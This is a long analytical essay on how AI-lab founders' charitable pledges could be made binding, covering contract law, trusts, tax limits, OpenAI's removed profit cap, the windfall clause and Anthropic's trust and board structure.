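- It received a charitable subscription, the legal term for a pledge to a charity. Under section 90(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, such a pledge can bind the donor "without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance".

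The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the Restatement as a guide to contract law. It binds nobody until a state's courts adopt it, and few have adopted section 90(2). Iowa's supreme court followed an early draft in 1974, when it enforced a telephone company's pledge to a college. In 1989, however, Massachusetts' highest court refused to make a man's estate pay the $25,000 he had orally promised his synagogue as he was dying. The synagogue had included the money in its budget for a new library, but the court ruled that this was not enough reliance.

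The leading case on consideration is *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank*, which New York's highest court decided in 1927. Mary Yates Johnston had promised the college $5,000, payable after her death, for a fund in her name to educate students for the ministry. She paid $1,000 early, then told the college she was withdrawing the rest. After she died, the college sued the bank handling her estate for the other $4,000 and won.

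Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to maintain the memorial in her name, and that this duty was what she got in return. A dissenting judge thought she had offered a gift and taken it back. Many law professors have found Cardozo's reasoning strained, and it shows how far a sympathetic court may go to find a contract. But even his reasoning depended on her having promised a particular sum to a particular college.

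### Why nobody could sue over the founders' pledge

The Anthropic founders' pledge doesn't specify a charity or a fixed sum. To enforce it, a judge would have to decide which charities should get a founder's $16 billion, and when.

GiveDirectly has spent money preparing for AI donations, but that doesn't help it legally, because no founder has promised it anything. The Massachusetts decision suggests that charities that have only included AI money in their plans would have an even weaker case.

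Other possible plaintiffs have little more chance of enforcing a pledge. State attorneys general can sue to protect assets that already belong to charity, but not shares that a founder still owns. Investors can sue over false statements in a company's filings, but Anthropic warned them that the pledges were revocable, and investors lose nothing when a founder keeps shares.

One founder might have a claim against another if the seven had each pledged in exchange for the others' pledges. Older courts sometimes enforced pledges on that basis, and Johnston's pledge form referred to "others subscribing". But the company describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and a promise that someone can withdraw at will is not a contract.

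### Signing with a named charity

The simplest binding option is a written agreement with one charity. The founder and the charity would:

1. fix a number of shares and a date for handing them over
2. record what the charity will do in return, such as running a programme or raising matching funds
3. state that the agreement binds the founder's estate
4. say where the shares go if the charity closes.

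Anthropic has made a promise with most of these details. In November 2026 it pledged $50 million through 2027 to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for Bay Area nonprofits, Canelakes reports. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local groups. A court would have far more specific terms to apply there than in the founders' pledge, which is more than 2,000 times larger.

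A signed agreement works only if the charity is willing to enforce it, and few charities like to sue donors. Many never get a signed agreement at all. In 2005 Larry Ellison promised Harvard University $115 million for a global health institute, but he withdrew the following year after Harvard's president resigned. Harvard had no signed agreement and did not sue.

US tax law generally forbids a founder's private foundation from paying a debt the founder personally owes to a charity. A founder who signed a contract to give billions and then moved all their shares to a foundation could therefore be left with a debt they couldn't pay. The founder can avoid this by having the foundation sign the agreement once it owns the shares.

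### The Founders Pledge contract

A founder who hasn't chosen any charities can promise the money to an intermediary. Founders Pledge has used a contract for this since 2015, in which an entrepreneur makes a legally binding promise to give away a share (originally at least 2%) of what they personally make from selling their company. If the company fails, they owe nothing. If they sell, the pledged share goes to Founders Pledge, and they recommend charities to receive it, with advice from its researchers.

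This solves the problem of the missing recipient. Founders Pledge can enforce the promise although neither side knows yet which charities will benefit.

By the mid-2020s its members had promised about $10 billion and paid roughly $1 billion, according to the organisation. Most members still own their companies and don't owe anything yet, so the unpaid 90% isn't a measure of broken promises. A fulfilment rate would compare what members paid with what they owed after selling, and the totals don't show how much they owed.

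The contract would need two changes to suit Anthropic's founders. The percentage would have to rise from 2% to 80%, which would make breaking the contract far more tempting and a lawsuit far more likely to be worth bringing. It would also need a final date, because a member owes money only after selling, so a founder who kept every share for life would owe nothing.

### Giving up the shares

With an irrevocable trust, the founder transfers shares to trustees who may use them only for charity. The trust document can set a date by which the trustees must spend everything. It doesn't have to name any charities, because the state attorney general can sue trustees who misuse the money. A trust the founder can revoke offers none of this protection, which is why Warner Bros. Discovery wanted Ellison's personal guarantee.

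The choice of trustees matters because a founder who is the only trustee can't back out of giving but can delay it for a long time, unless the trust document sets a deadline. Tax law treats a trust devoted entirely to charity much like a private foundation, so similar rules on payouts and shareholdings apply.

A transfer to a donor-advised fund takes less work, but founders who want to avoid capital gains tax must give the shares away before arranging to sell them. In *Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023), the US Tax Court ruled that a couple owed tax on the gain from family company shares they had given to a donor-advised fund two days before a buyer took the company over, because the sale was by then almost certain. Founders of listed companies can avoid the tax more easily, because the fund can sell their shares on the stock market at any time.

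### How Anthropic's employees bound themselves

Many Anthropic employees have already given away shares or promised them under a formal company plan. To encourage pledges, the company in its early years offered to donate three shares for every one that new recruits pledged to charity, on up to half of their equity. It later cut the match to one share for one, on up to a quarter of an employee's equity. According to Canelakes, plan documents that the company filed before the IPO still give longer-serving employees the 3-to-1 match and newer ones the 1-to-1 match.

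The table shows what happens if an employee with 10,000 shares pledges as much as possible.

| Terms | Employee pledges | Anthropic adds | Charity gets | Employee keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-to-1, up to half | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 1-to-1, up to a quarter | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 |

At the offer price, the charity would get $1.66 million under the older terms and $415,000 under the newer ones. An employee on the older terms could send $332 to charity by pledging an $83 share, giving up only the $52 they would have kept after tax by selling it.

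About half of Anthropic's staff take part, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). TechCrunch estimated in November that they had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company would add roughly $53 billion, both at about $95 a share. That is 2.3 matching shares for each pledged share, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the 3-to-1 match. If half of the company's roughly 5,300 employees have pledged, the average pledge is nearly $9 million. Early employees, who got their shares when the company was small, probably account for most of the total.

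Employees can't take back shares already in donor-advised funds, but the $23 billion is an estimate of what they have pledged, and they may still hold some of it. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the figures the company shared with prospective investors already showed a large non-cash expense from its giving.

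While Anthropic was private, employees who wanted to fund a charity immediately had to find someone willing to pay cash. *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* gives the example of an employee, Alice, who donates $25,000 of stock to Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and the company's match raises the donation to $100,000. Another donor, Dave, sends $100,000 in cash to the charity Alice has chosen, and in return he decides where the proceeds of the shares go when they can be sold. Anthropic's value has since risen about 25-fold from the $60 billion assumed in the example, so Dave's charities would have received far more than Alice's, though later.

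The employees' pledges are weaker evidence of character than they look, because the match rewarded them for pledging and many pledged when the shares were worth much less. Charities can still count on the employees' donations more than on the founders' pledge, because employees can't take back shares they have already transferred, while the founders could still keep everything.

### The lock-up

The founders' best reason for not having transferred more shares is their lock-up. It lasts up to 365 days but could end early, after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027. Investors want a lock-up because the share price would fall if a founder sold billions of dollars of stock in the first weeks of trading.

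But the founders could have given away private shares before the lock-up began, as Dario Amodei did with 4.6 million shares and Moskovitz and Tuna did with their whole stake. Until the IPO, founders who planned to use private foundations had a reason to wait, because going public would raise the tax deduction for such gifts.

### Tax and limits on shareholdings

Founders can save tax by spreading out their gifts, but the saving is small relative to the gift. Suppose a founder sells $200 million of shares every year, has no other income and gives $16 billion of shares to a donor-advised fund at once. The founder can deduct up to 30% of income, or $60 million a year, in the year of the gift and the next five years, for a total of $360 million. If the founder spread the same gift over 20 years, the deductions would total $1.2 billion. At a federal saving of 35 cents per dollar deducted, the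 slower schedule would save an extra $294 million, less than 2% of the gift. The founder avoids capital gains tax on the donated shares either way.

The limit on foundations' business holdings could affect the founders more, depending on how they organise their giving. A private foundation and its insiders together generally can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares. If they do, the foundation must sell the excess, usually within five years of receiving it as a gift, or pay a penalty tax. A foundation that holds no more than 2% of the votes and 2% of the value is exempt. Congress has extended these limits to donor-advised funds.

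To give away 80%, the average founder would donate about 193 million shares, or 1.1% of Anthropic. If each founder used a separate foundation, each foundation would be under the 2% limit. If all seven gave to one joint foundation, it would own about 8% of the company, and the founders, as its main donors, would count as insiders. They jointly control 50.1% of the general votes, so the foundation would probably have to sell most of its shares. That would do charity little harm, because a foundation with everything in one AI company should sell some shares anyway. The rule may discourage the founders from pooling their gifts, but it doesn't stop any of them from giving.

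### Unsettled plans

The founders may not know yet what they want to fund, and a poor choice of charity could waste billions. An irrevocable trust or a contract with an intermediary lets them commit the money now and choose the charities later.

A binding pledge is harder to design if it has to allow for spending that charities can't do. Charities in the US can't support political candidates, and the law limits their lobbying. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes describes the gift as policy spending, not charity. One Anthropic employee who pledged half of their equity to charities has since written that the pledge may have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good. A founder who thinks the next few years of AI policy will be decisive could reasonably hesitate to make 80% of their shares unavailable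 for political spending.

The company also chose flexibility for its own giving. It set up its Public Benefit Fund as an LLC instead of a charity "to give adjustability between different forms of giving", according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). But it ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. If the founders ruled out the same uses for their own shares, they would lose the best argument for staying out of a binding charitable arrangement.

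Founders can give away shares without losing their votes, so keeping control of the company is a weak reason to hold on to them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the agreements giving Dario Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders are irrevocable. Anthropic also pays its employee match in shares that carry almost no votes.

### Is keeping the option to withdraw suspicious?

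Sceptics can say that donors who want the freedom to change their minds may use it. Ellison was free under his pledge to decide that a for-profit institute served his philanthropic aims, and Buffett was free to drop the Gates Foundation from his estate. Contracts with the charities that lost out would have prevented both decisions.

Defenders can rightly answer that almost no billionaire signs a binding promise to give away most of a fortune, so we can infer little about a founder who hasn't signed one. Some of the forum users who want binding pledges also accept that a person's plans may be too complicated to write into a contract. A founder might worry about a divorce or a lawsuit against the company, and lawyers tend to advise clients not to owe billions of dollars without a good reason.

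The practical reasons could explain why the founders haven't given most of the shares away, but not why they haven't set a final date for doing so. Setting a date would cost them almost nothing in tax, would not break the lock-up and would let them choose the charities later. The lack of a date is therefore the best evidence that the founders value their freedom to delay, though they may have good reasons for this.

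### What founders could do before the lock-up ends

Lock-up agreements often allow gifts if the recipient accepts the same ban on selling. Anthropic's employees can't rely on that exception for most of their shares, and the founders may not be able to either. The banks that managed the IPO can usually waive the restriction, but the table assumes they don't.

| Step | Possible during the lock-up? | Who could enforce it? | What could the founder still change? |
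|---|---|---|---|
| Give cash from shares sold in the IPO | Yes | The gift would be complete | Nothing, except advice on grants from a donor-advised fund |
| Sign a contract to give shares to a named charity later | Probably | The charity | Nothing without the charity's consent |
| Sign a contract with an intermediary, with a final date | Probably | The intermediary | The charities that benefit |
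| Move shares to an irrevocable trust or donor-advised fund | Only if the lock-up allows gifts | The attorney general (trust) or nobody, since the fund would own the shares | Usually the charities that benefit |
| Write the pledge into a will | Yes | Nobody while the founder is alive | Everything |

The two contracts need careful wording, because lock-ups often forbid both selling shares and agreeing to dispose of them. A founder could promise a cash amount that depends on the share price on a later date. Lock-ups also tend to ban swaps like the one between Alice and Dave, because those pass on the gains and losses from owning the shares.

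Founders who sold shares in the IPO already have cash that the lock-up doesn't cover. Jack Clark's planned sale of 3.4 million shares would have brought in about $280 million before tax and fees, enough for a substantial first gift.

Some forum users suggested that people who sign a giving pledge should update their wills at the same time. This would protect charities if a founder died suddenly, when the family might otherwise inherit the shares. But the founder could rewrite the will at any time. A founder who wanted to bind their estate could instead sign a contract to pay a charity at death, as Johnston did with Allegheny College.

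Founders could also bind themselves to only part of a pledge. If each of the seven signed a contract covering a quarter of their pledge, an average founder would owe about $4 billion at the offer price and could still withdraw the other $12 billion. Charities could then count on about $28 billion, more than the employees' pledges were worth by TechCrunch's estimate.

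## OpenAI's profit cap and how it was removed

A founder's contract or trust can cover only what that founder owns, but OpenAI's profit cap applied to all its investors and employees. OpenAI introduced the cap in 2019 and assigned any profit above it to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit 26% of them.

### How the cap worked

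OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that expected to live on donations. By 2018 its board had concluded that donations could never pay for the computing power it needed, so the following March it announced a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and set out the terms:

1. Each investor and employee agreed in advance on the most they could earn.
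2. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times the money they had put in.
3. Any profit above the limits belonged to the nonprofit.
4. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of its members could hold financial stakes, and only members without a stake could vote on payouts to investors.

Someone who invested $10 million could therefore earn at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch gave at the time. If that investor's share of the profits came to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. If it came to $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap would cost investors money only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, which is partly why they accepted it.

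The cap was far more binding than a founder's pledge, because investors signed agreements that included it and the nonprofit had a legal claim to the excess. The weak point was the nonprofit's board, whose directors had to defend that claim while also making sure the company could raise money. OpenAI had also left itself some room to make changes, writing in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

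### Later changes to the cap

The cap of 100 times their investment applied only to the first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Microsoft invested after that round, Fortune (2019) reported. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". At a cap of 7 times, for example, a $10 million investment could earn at most $70 million.

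By contrast, *The Economist* reported in 2023 that a new rule would loosen the cap, raising it by 20% a year from 2025. A cap of 100 times would double in about four years, reach 619 times after ten and pass 3,800 times after twenty. The first investor's $1 billion limit would become $6.2 billion in a decade. An investor who had just reached the cap would lose gains to it only if the investment kept growing by more than 20% a year, which few large companies manage for long.

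The first investors may have been close to their limit by then, in which case the cap was about to cost them a lot of money for the first time. If they bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less, their stakes would have reached 100 times what they paid when investors valued the company at $300 billion in 2025, ignoring dilution from new shares.

### The plan to restructure

In September 2024 OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. According to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), it was considering becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a public purpose, and leaving the nonprofit with a minority stake. Bloomberg had reported that Altman might receive 7% of the company. Altman told staff there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake", although he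 and the finance chief said investors were worried that he had none.

The first version of the plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two groups objected in April 2025:

- Former employees asked to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They described the nonprofit's control as a "fundamental safeguard" that kept the company to its mission and helped it recruit people.
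- A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to step in. In their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets flow to private profit. They wanted an independent valuation of those assets and their transfer to charities with no ties to OpenAI.

OpenAI's own founding documents supported the coalition's position. OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

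OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition that May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). By then the company had dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control, so they argued that the petition attacked a plan that no longer existed. They also said that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its interests in the company, which nobody had taken, and that in 2019 it had received a fair price for what it handed over, partly as a capped stake of its own.

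The lawyers were frank that OpenAI was ending the cap to attract investment. Many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI couldn't offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made it a condition that the structure change soon. Japan's SoftBank reportedly made $22.5 billion depend on the change (SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025)). The lawyers added that without new investment OpenAI would lose to rivals with no charitable mission, including Musk's xAI.

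A freelance journalist's account, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, took the letter as a sign that OpenAI feared slower fundraising more than the dangers it was founded to prevent. That may be unfair, because a lab that can't buy computing power can't do much about those dangers. But the letter does establish that OpenAI abandoned the cap because of investors' demands, not because of any flaw in the cap as a way of sharing wealth.

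### What the attorneys general required

Because the nonprofit's assets already belonged to charity, state attorneys general could sue to protect them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was ready to sue, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Altman reportedly told him that OpenAI would neither leave California nor sue the state if Bonta blocked the plan.

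Both let the deal go ahead in October 2025 in return for commitments, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most fully:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It does so through a special class of shares, Class N.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
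- A committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of an AI model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its staff, research and technology free of charge.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to any loss of its own power to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review the change and bill the nonprofit for them.

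These terms bind OpenAI more tightly than any pledge binds a founder. OpenAI and the state both signed the memorandum, neither can end it alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

The terms also leave large gaps. The nonprofit's board may give up its Class N shares, and California gets only notice and whatever power to sue it already had. When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of them were overseeing themselves. One more director was due to leave the company's board within a year. CalMatters reported critics' complaints that the agreement was full of loopholes, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* questioned how effective the safeguards would be.

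The biggest omission for the question of AI wealth is that neither California nor Delaware required the nonprofit to spend a particular amount or limited what investors could earn. California accepted the price as financially fair to the nonprofit but relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers.

### What the nonprofit received

OpenAI's board chair announced the new structure on 28 October 2025 in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. All of these shares can rise in value without limit. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation has complete voting control over the choice of directors.

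It also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of extra shares increases with the price. The price would have to grow by more than 16.6% a year to reach that threshold.

The OpenAI Foundation held assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The Foundation had started the year with about $14 million. It was now the largest US charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

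So far it has given away very little of this. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets. In the eight months before December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Foundation has promised $25 billion to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI, but has set no timetable. At the recent rate of approval, committing that sum would take about 17 years.

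The Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the 5% payout rule, which would otherwise require it to pay out around $8 billion a year. In its defence, it had almost no staff or money two years ago, and nearly all its wealth is in a company whose shares do not yet trade publicly. OpenAI plans an IPO in 2027, after which that defence will be much weaker.

### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

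Outsiders can't calculate the nonprofit's old claim exactly, because OpenAI has not published the total that investors and employees could have earned. The comparison below assumes that:

- investors and employees collect everything up to their limits before the nonprofit gets anything
- the company's value equals all the profits it will ever pay out, in today's money
- the nonprofit's small capped stake and its new warrant are worth nothing
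- the Foundation keeps its 26%, although selling new shares will reduce it.

The first three rows use different guesses about the limits, and the last shows the new terms.

| Terms | Company worth $500 billion | Company worth $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Old: others can earn up to $400 billion | $100 billion | $4.6 trillion |
| Old: others can earn up to $1 trillion | Nothing | $4 trillion |
| Old: $400 billion limit after rising 20% a year for 14 years | Nothing | Nothing |
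| New: 26% of the shares | $130 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The exchange looks reasonable at about $500 billion, the value investors put on OpenAI in October 2025. If OpenAI becomes worth ten times that, the nonprofit will have given up $3.3 trillion in the first case and $2.7 trillion in the second. The warrant would barely help, because it starts to pay only at about that value. The cap was designed for this outcome, in which one company captures an enormous share of the economy's gains, and the new terms are much worse for the public if it happens.

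The third row complicates criticism that compares the 26% with the original 2019 terms, because OpenAI had apparently already weakened those terms. If the 20% annual increase applied to every investor, the nonprofit's old claim was already shrinking, and after 14 years it would have received nothing even if the company were worth $5 trillion.

The table also understates the old claim at low company valuations. A right to everything above $1 trillion is worth something even when the company is worth $500 billion, because the company might grow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion, and gave up the bulk of them. He compared the deal to a mugger who demands all your money and settles for half. In the deal's favor, the nonprofit's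 26% stake was worth a third more than the $97.4 billion Musk had offered for the nonprofit that February, a bid OpenAI's lawyers dismissed as a sham.

The strongest defence of the exchange is that it made OpenAI more valuable. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, so the Foundation's stake would be worth about $222 billion if it still owned 26%. Under the old terms, with a $400 billion limit, OpenAI would have had to be worth about $622 billion for the nonprofit to have as much. The exchange therefore left the nonprofit better off if keeping the cap would have held OpenAI's value below that, which is plausible given how many investors refused to buy capped interests. The defence is harder to make at a value of $5 trillion, because a capped OpenAI would have to have been worth less than $1.7 trillion, about a third as much.

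### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued the company, Altman and Brockman, saying they had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. His claims included breach of charitable trust (misuse of assets held for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. He asked the court to remove Altman from the board and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. In April 2025, California had refused to let him sue on the state's behalf.

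OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known this and sued because he couldn't control the company. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

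The verdict is therefore weak evidence that the restructuring was lawful, but it shows how hard it is for a donor to hold a charity to its original purpose. Musk is the richest man in the world and had a real grievance, whatever his motives, but he lost because he sued too late. Smaller donors would have had even less chance. The two attorneys general got more from OpenAI by negotiating than Musk did by suing.

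### A broken limit or a successful rescue?

Sceptics of voluntary commitments can read this history as a warning. OpenAI kept the cap while it cost investors nothing. When the company needed tens of billions of dollars and the first investors' returns were nearing the limit, investors made removing the cap a condition of their money, and the nonprofit's directors agreed. The cap was not a credible commitment by Schelling's test, because OpenAI now stood to lose more by keeping it than by breaking it. An undated personal pledge looks even weaker than the cap, which was a written limit with a named beneficiary.

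Others can read the cap's removal as a success for the law, because OpenAI had to compensate the nonprofit. The nonprofit ended up with shares worth more than everything the seven Anthropic founders have pledged. Charities get no such compensation if a founder withdraws a personal pledge.

The second reading is right about control, since the first plan would have removed the nonprofit's oversight and OpenAI changed it after pressure from both states. It is less convincing about the money. The 2024 plan already included a minority stake for the nonprofit, and the published conditions cover who appoints directors and who can halt a release, not the size of the stake. The attorneys general may have privately pushed the stake up to 26%, but they haven't shown how much they raised it.

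I think the deal's effect on the rest of the wealth matters more. Under the cap, profits beyond a certain point went to the nonprofit without anyone having to choose to donate them, but those profits now belong to shareholders. Brockman, who has made no public giving pledge, testified that his stake is worth about $30 billion.

### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different way to bind AI companies, a contract in which a company promises to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever become extremely large. They measured profits against world economic output, so the promise would matter only if a company became far richer than any in history. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax bands. The dollar amounts here assume world output of $120 trillion a year.

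| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of that band the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with annual profits of $300 billion would owe 1% of $180 billion, or $1.8 billion. With profits of $2 trillion, it would owe $10.8 billion on the second band and $160 billion on the third, about 8.5% of the total. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would entitle it to $520 billion of those profits if the company paid them all out. The clause would give charity more than a 26% stake would only if profits passed about $16 trillion a year.

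The low rates are deliberate. A company signing today would probably never owe anything, so the promise costs it very little and might earn it goodwill from staff, governments and the public. Its investors also have less reason to object than OpenAI's did, because they would keep at least half of every extra dollar, while OpenAI's would have kept nothing above their cap.

The same feature makes the clause fragile. Like the profit cap, it requires little of a company at signing and a great deal if the company succeeds. A company that owed $170 billion a year would have a strong reason to renegotiate, so much would depend on who the other party to the contract was. A body whose directors also ran the company could agree to almost anything, as OpenAI's nonprofit showed. An independent trust would be harder to persuade, particularly if an attorney general had to approve any change.

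No leading AI lab is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit cap came closest, and under it OpenAI promised the public far more than it would have under the clause.

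## Anthropic's trust, charter and share classes

OpenAI once limited what its investors could earn, but Anthropic never has. Most of Anthropic's commitments concern who runs the company. Its charter requires directors to weigh the public's interests as well as stockholders', and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of those directors. The seven co-founders jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Breaking these rules would be much harder than withdrawing a personal pledge, but the rules don't cover what the founders do with their own shares.

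Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic still owns the fund.

### The duty to balance interests

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. In its IPO filing, Anthropic lists what its directors must balance:

- the financial interests of stockholders
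- the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Directors of an ordinary company who gave up a lot of profit for the public's sake would risk a lawsuit from stockholders. Anthropic's directors face much less of that risk, but the law protects directors who want to help the public more than it pushes others to do so. Anthropic made the same point when it announced the trust in 2023, writing that its corporate form permits directors to balance the interests of stockholders and the public but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

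Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million of shares. The IPO therefore cut the stake needed to sue from 2%, worth roughly $28 billion at the offer price, to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares. A worker who lost a job to AI still couldn't sue without owning shares and meeting that threshold, alone or with other stockholders.

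Winning in court would also be difficult, because a court will normally accept the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no personal interest in it and chose something a sensible person could approve.

Courts have rarely had to apply this duty. Delaware created the public benefit corporation only in 2013, and most companies that chose the form are private, with few stockholders. People who care about a neglected public purpose usually own no shares, and stockholders who sue usually want more profit.

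Even a strict court could not use the public benefit duty to make Anthropic share its wealth, because the board could satisfy it through safety research and discounts for nonprofits without giving away any stock. According to Willison (2026), the 2021 charter described the public benefit as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and the company later adopted the present wording; neither version mentions profits.

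Delaware's default rule lets a company rewrite its purpose, or stop being a public benefit corporation, if the board proposes the change and a majority of the votes approve it. At Anthropic, the trust elects most of the board and the founders have most of the votes, so either could normally block the change. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if somebody with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's share.

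Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to stockholders on their purpose at least every two years. Anthropic goes further by making its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and planning to issue one every year. One of the report's five headings is "AI's benefits are shared by everyone", and the trustees add a commentary at the end. Regular reports should make it easier to spot neglect of the company's purpose, although Anthropic assesses its own performance.

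### How the trust chooses its members

In 2021 Anthropic's founders wrote a body like the trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the agreements for the company's first major investment round, but it was not due to elect a director until 2023. That year Anthropic changed its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold and which lets it choose directors. The company called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the design to others.

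The board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, although they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, so they do not gain financially when the company does.

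Only one of the original five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, still serves. He chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July; and the Harvard physicist Chris Stubbs, who joined in October (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was empty when the company filed for its IPO.

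The trustees have been slow to fill vacancies before. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware in 2024. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he complained that the trust had not replaced either of the two trustees who had left months earlier.

### What the trust can and cannot decide

The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the board, which appoints and supervises the chief executive. The trust gained this power in stages, starting with one of five seats.

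An empty seat can weaken it. In loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous writer sets out the seven-seat board as it stood on 7 October 2026:

| Who elects the director | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Investors with preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

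The trust had not replaced Jay Kreps in the five months since he resigned in May. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie under the charter then in force, unless he had a conflict of interest. Directors don't always vote with those who elected them, but the vacancy left the trust without the majority it was entitled to.

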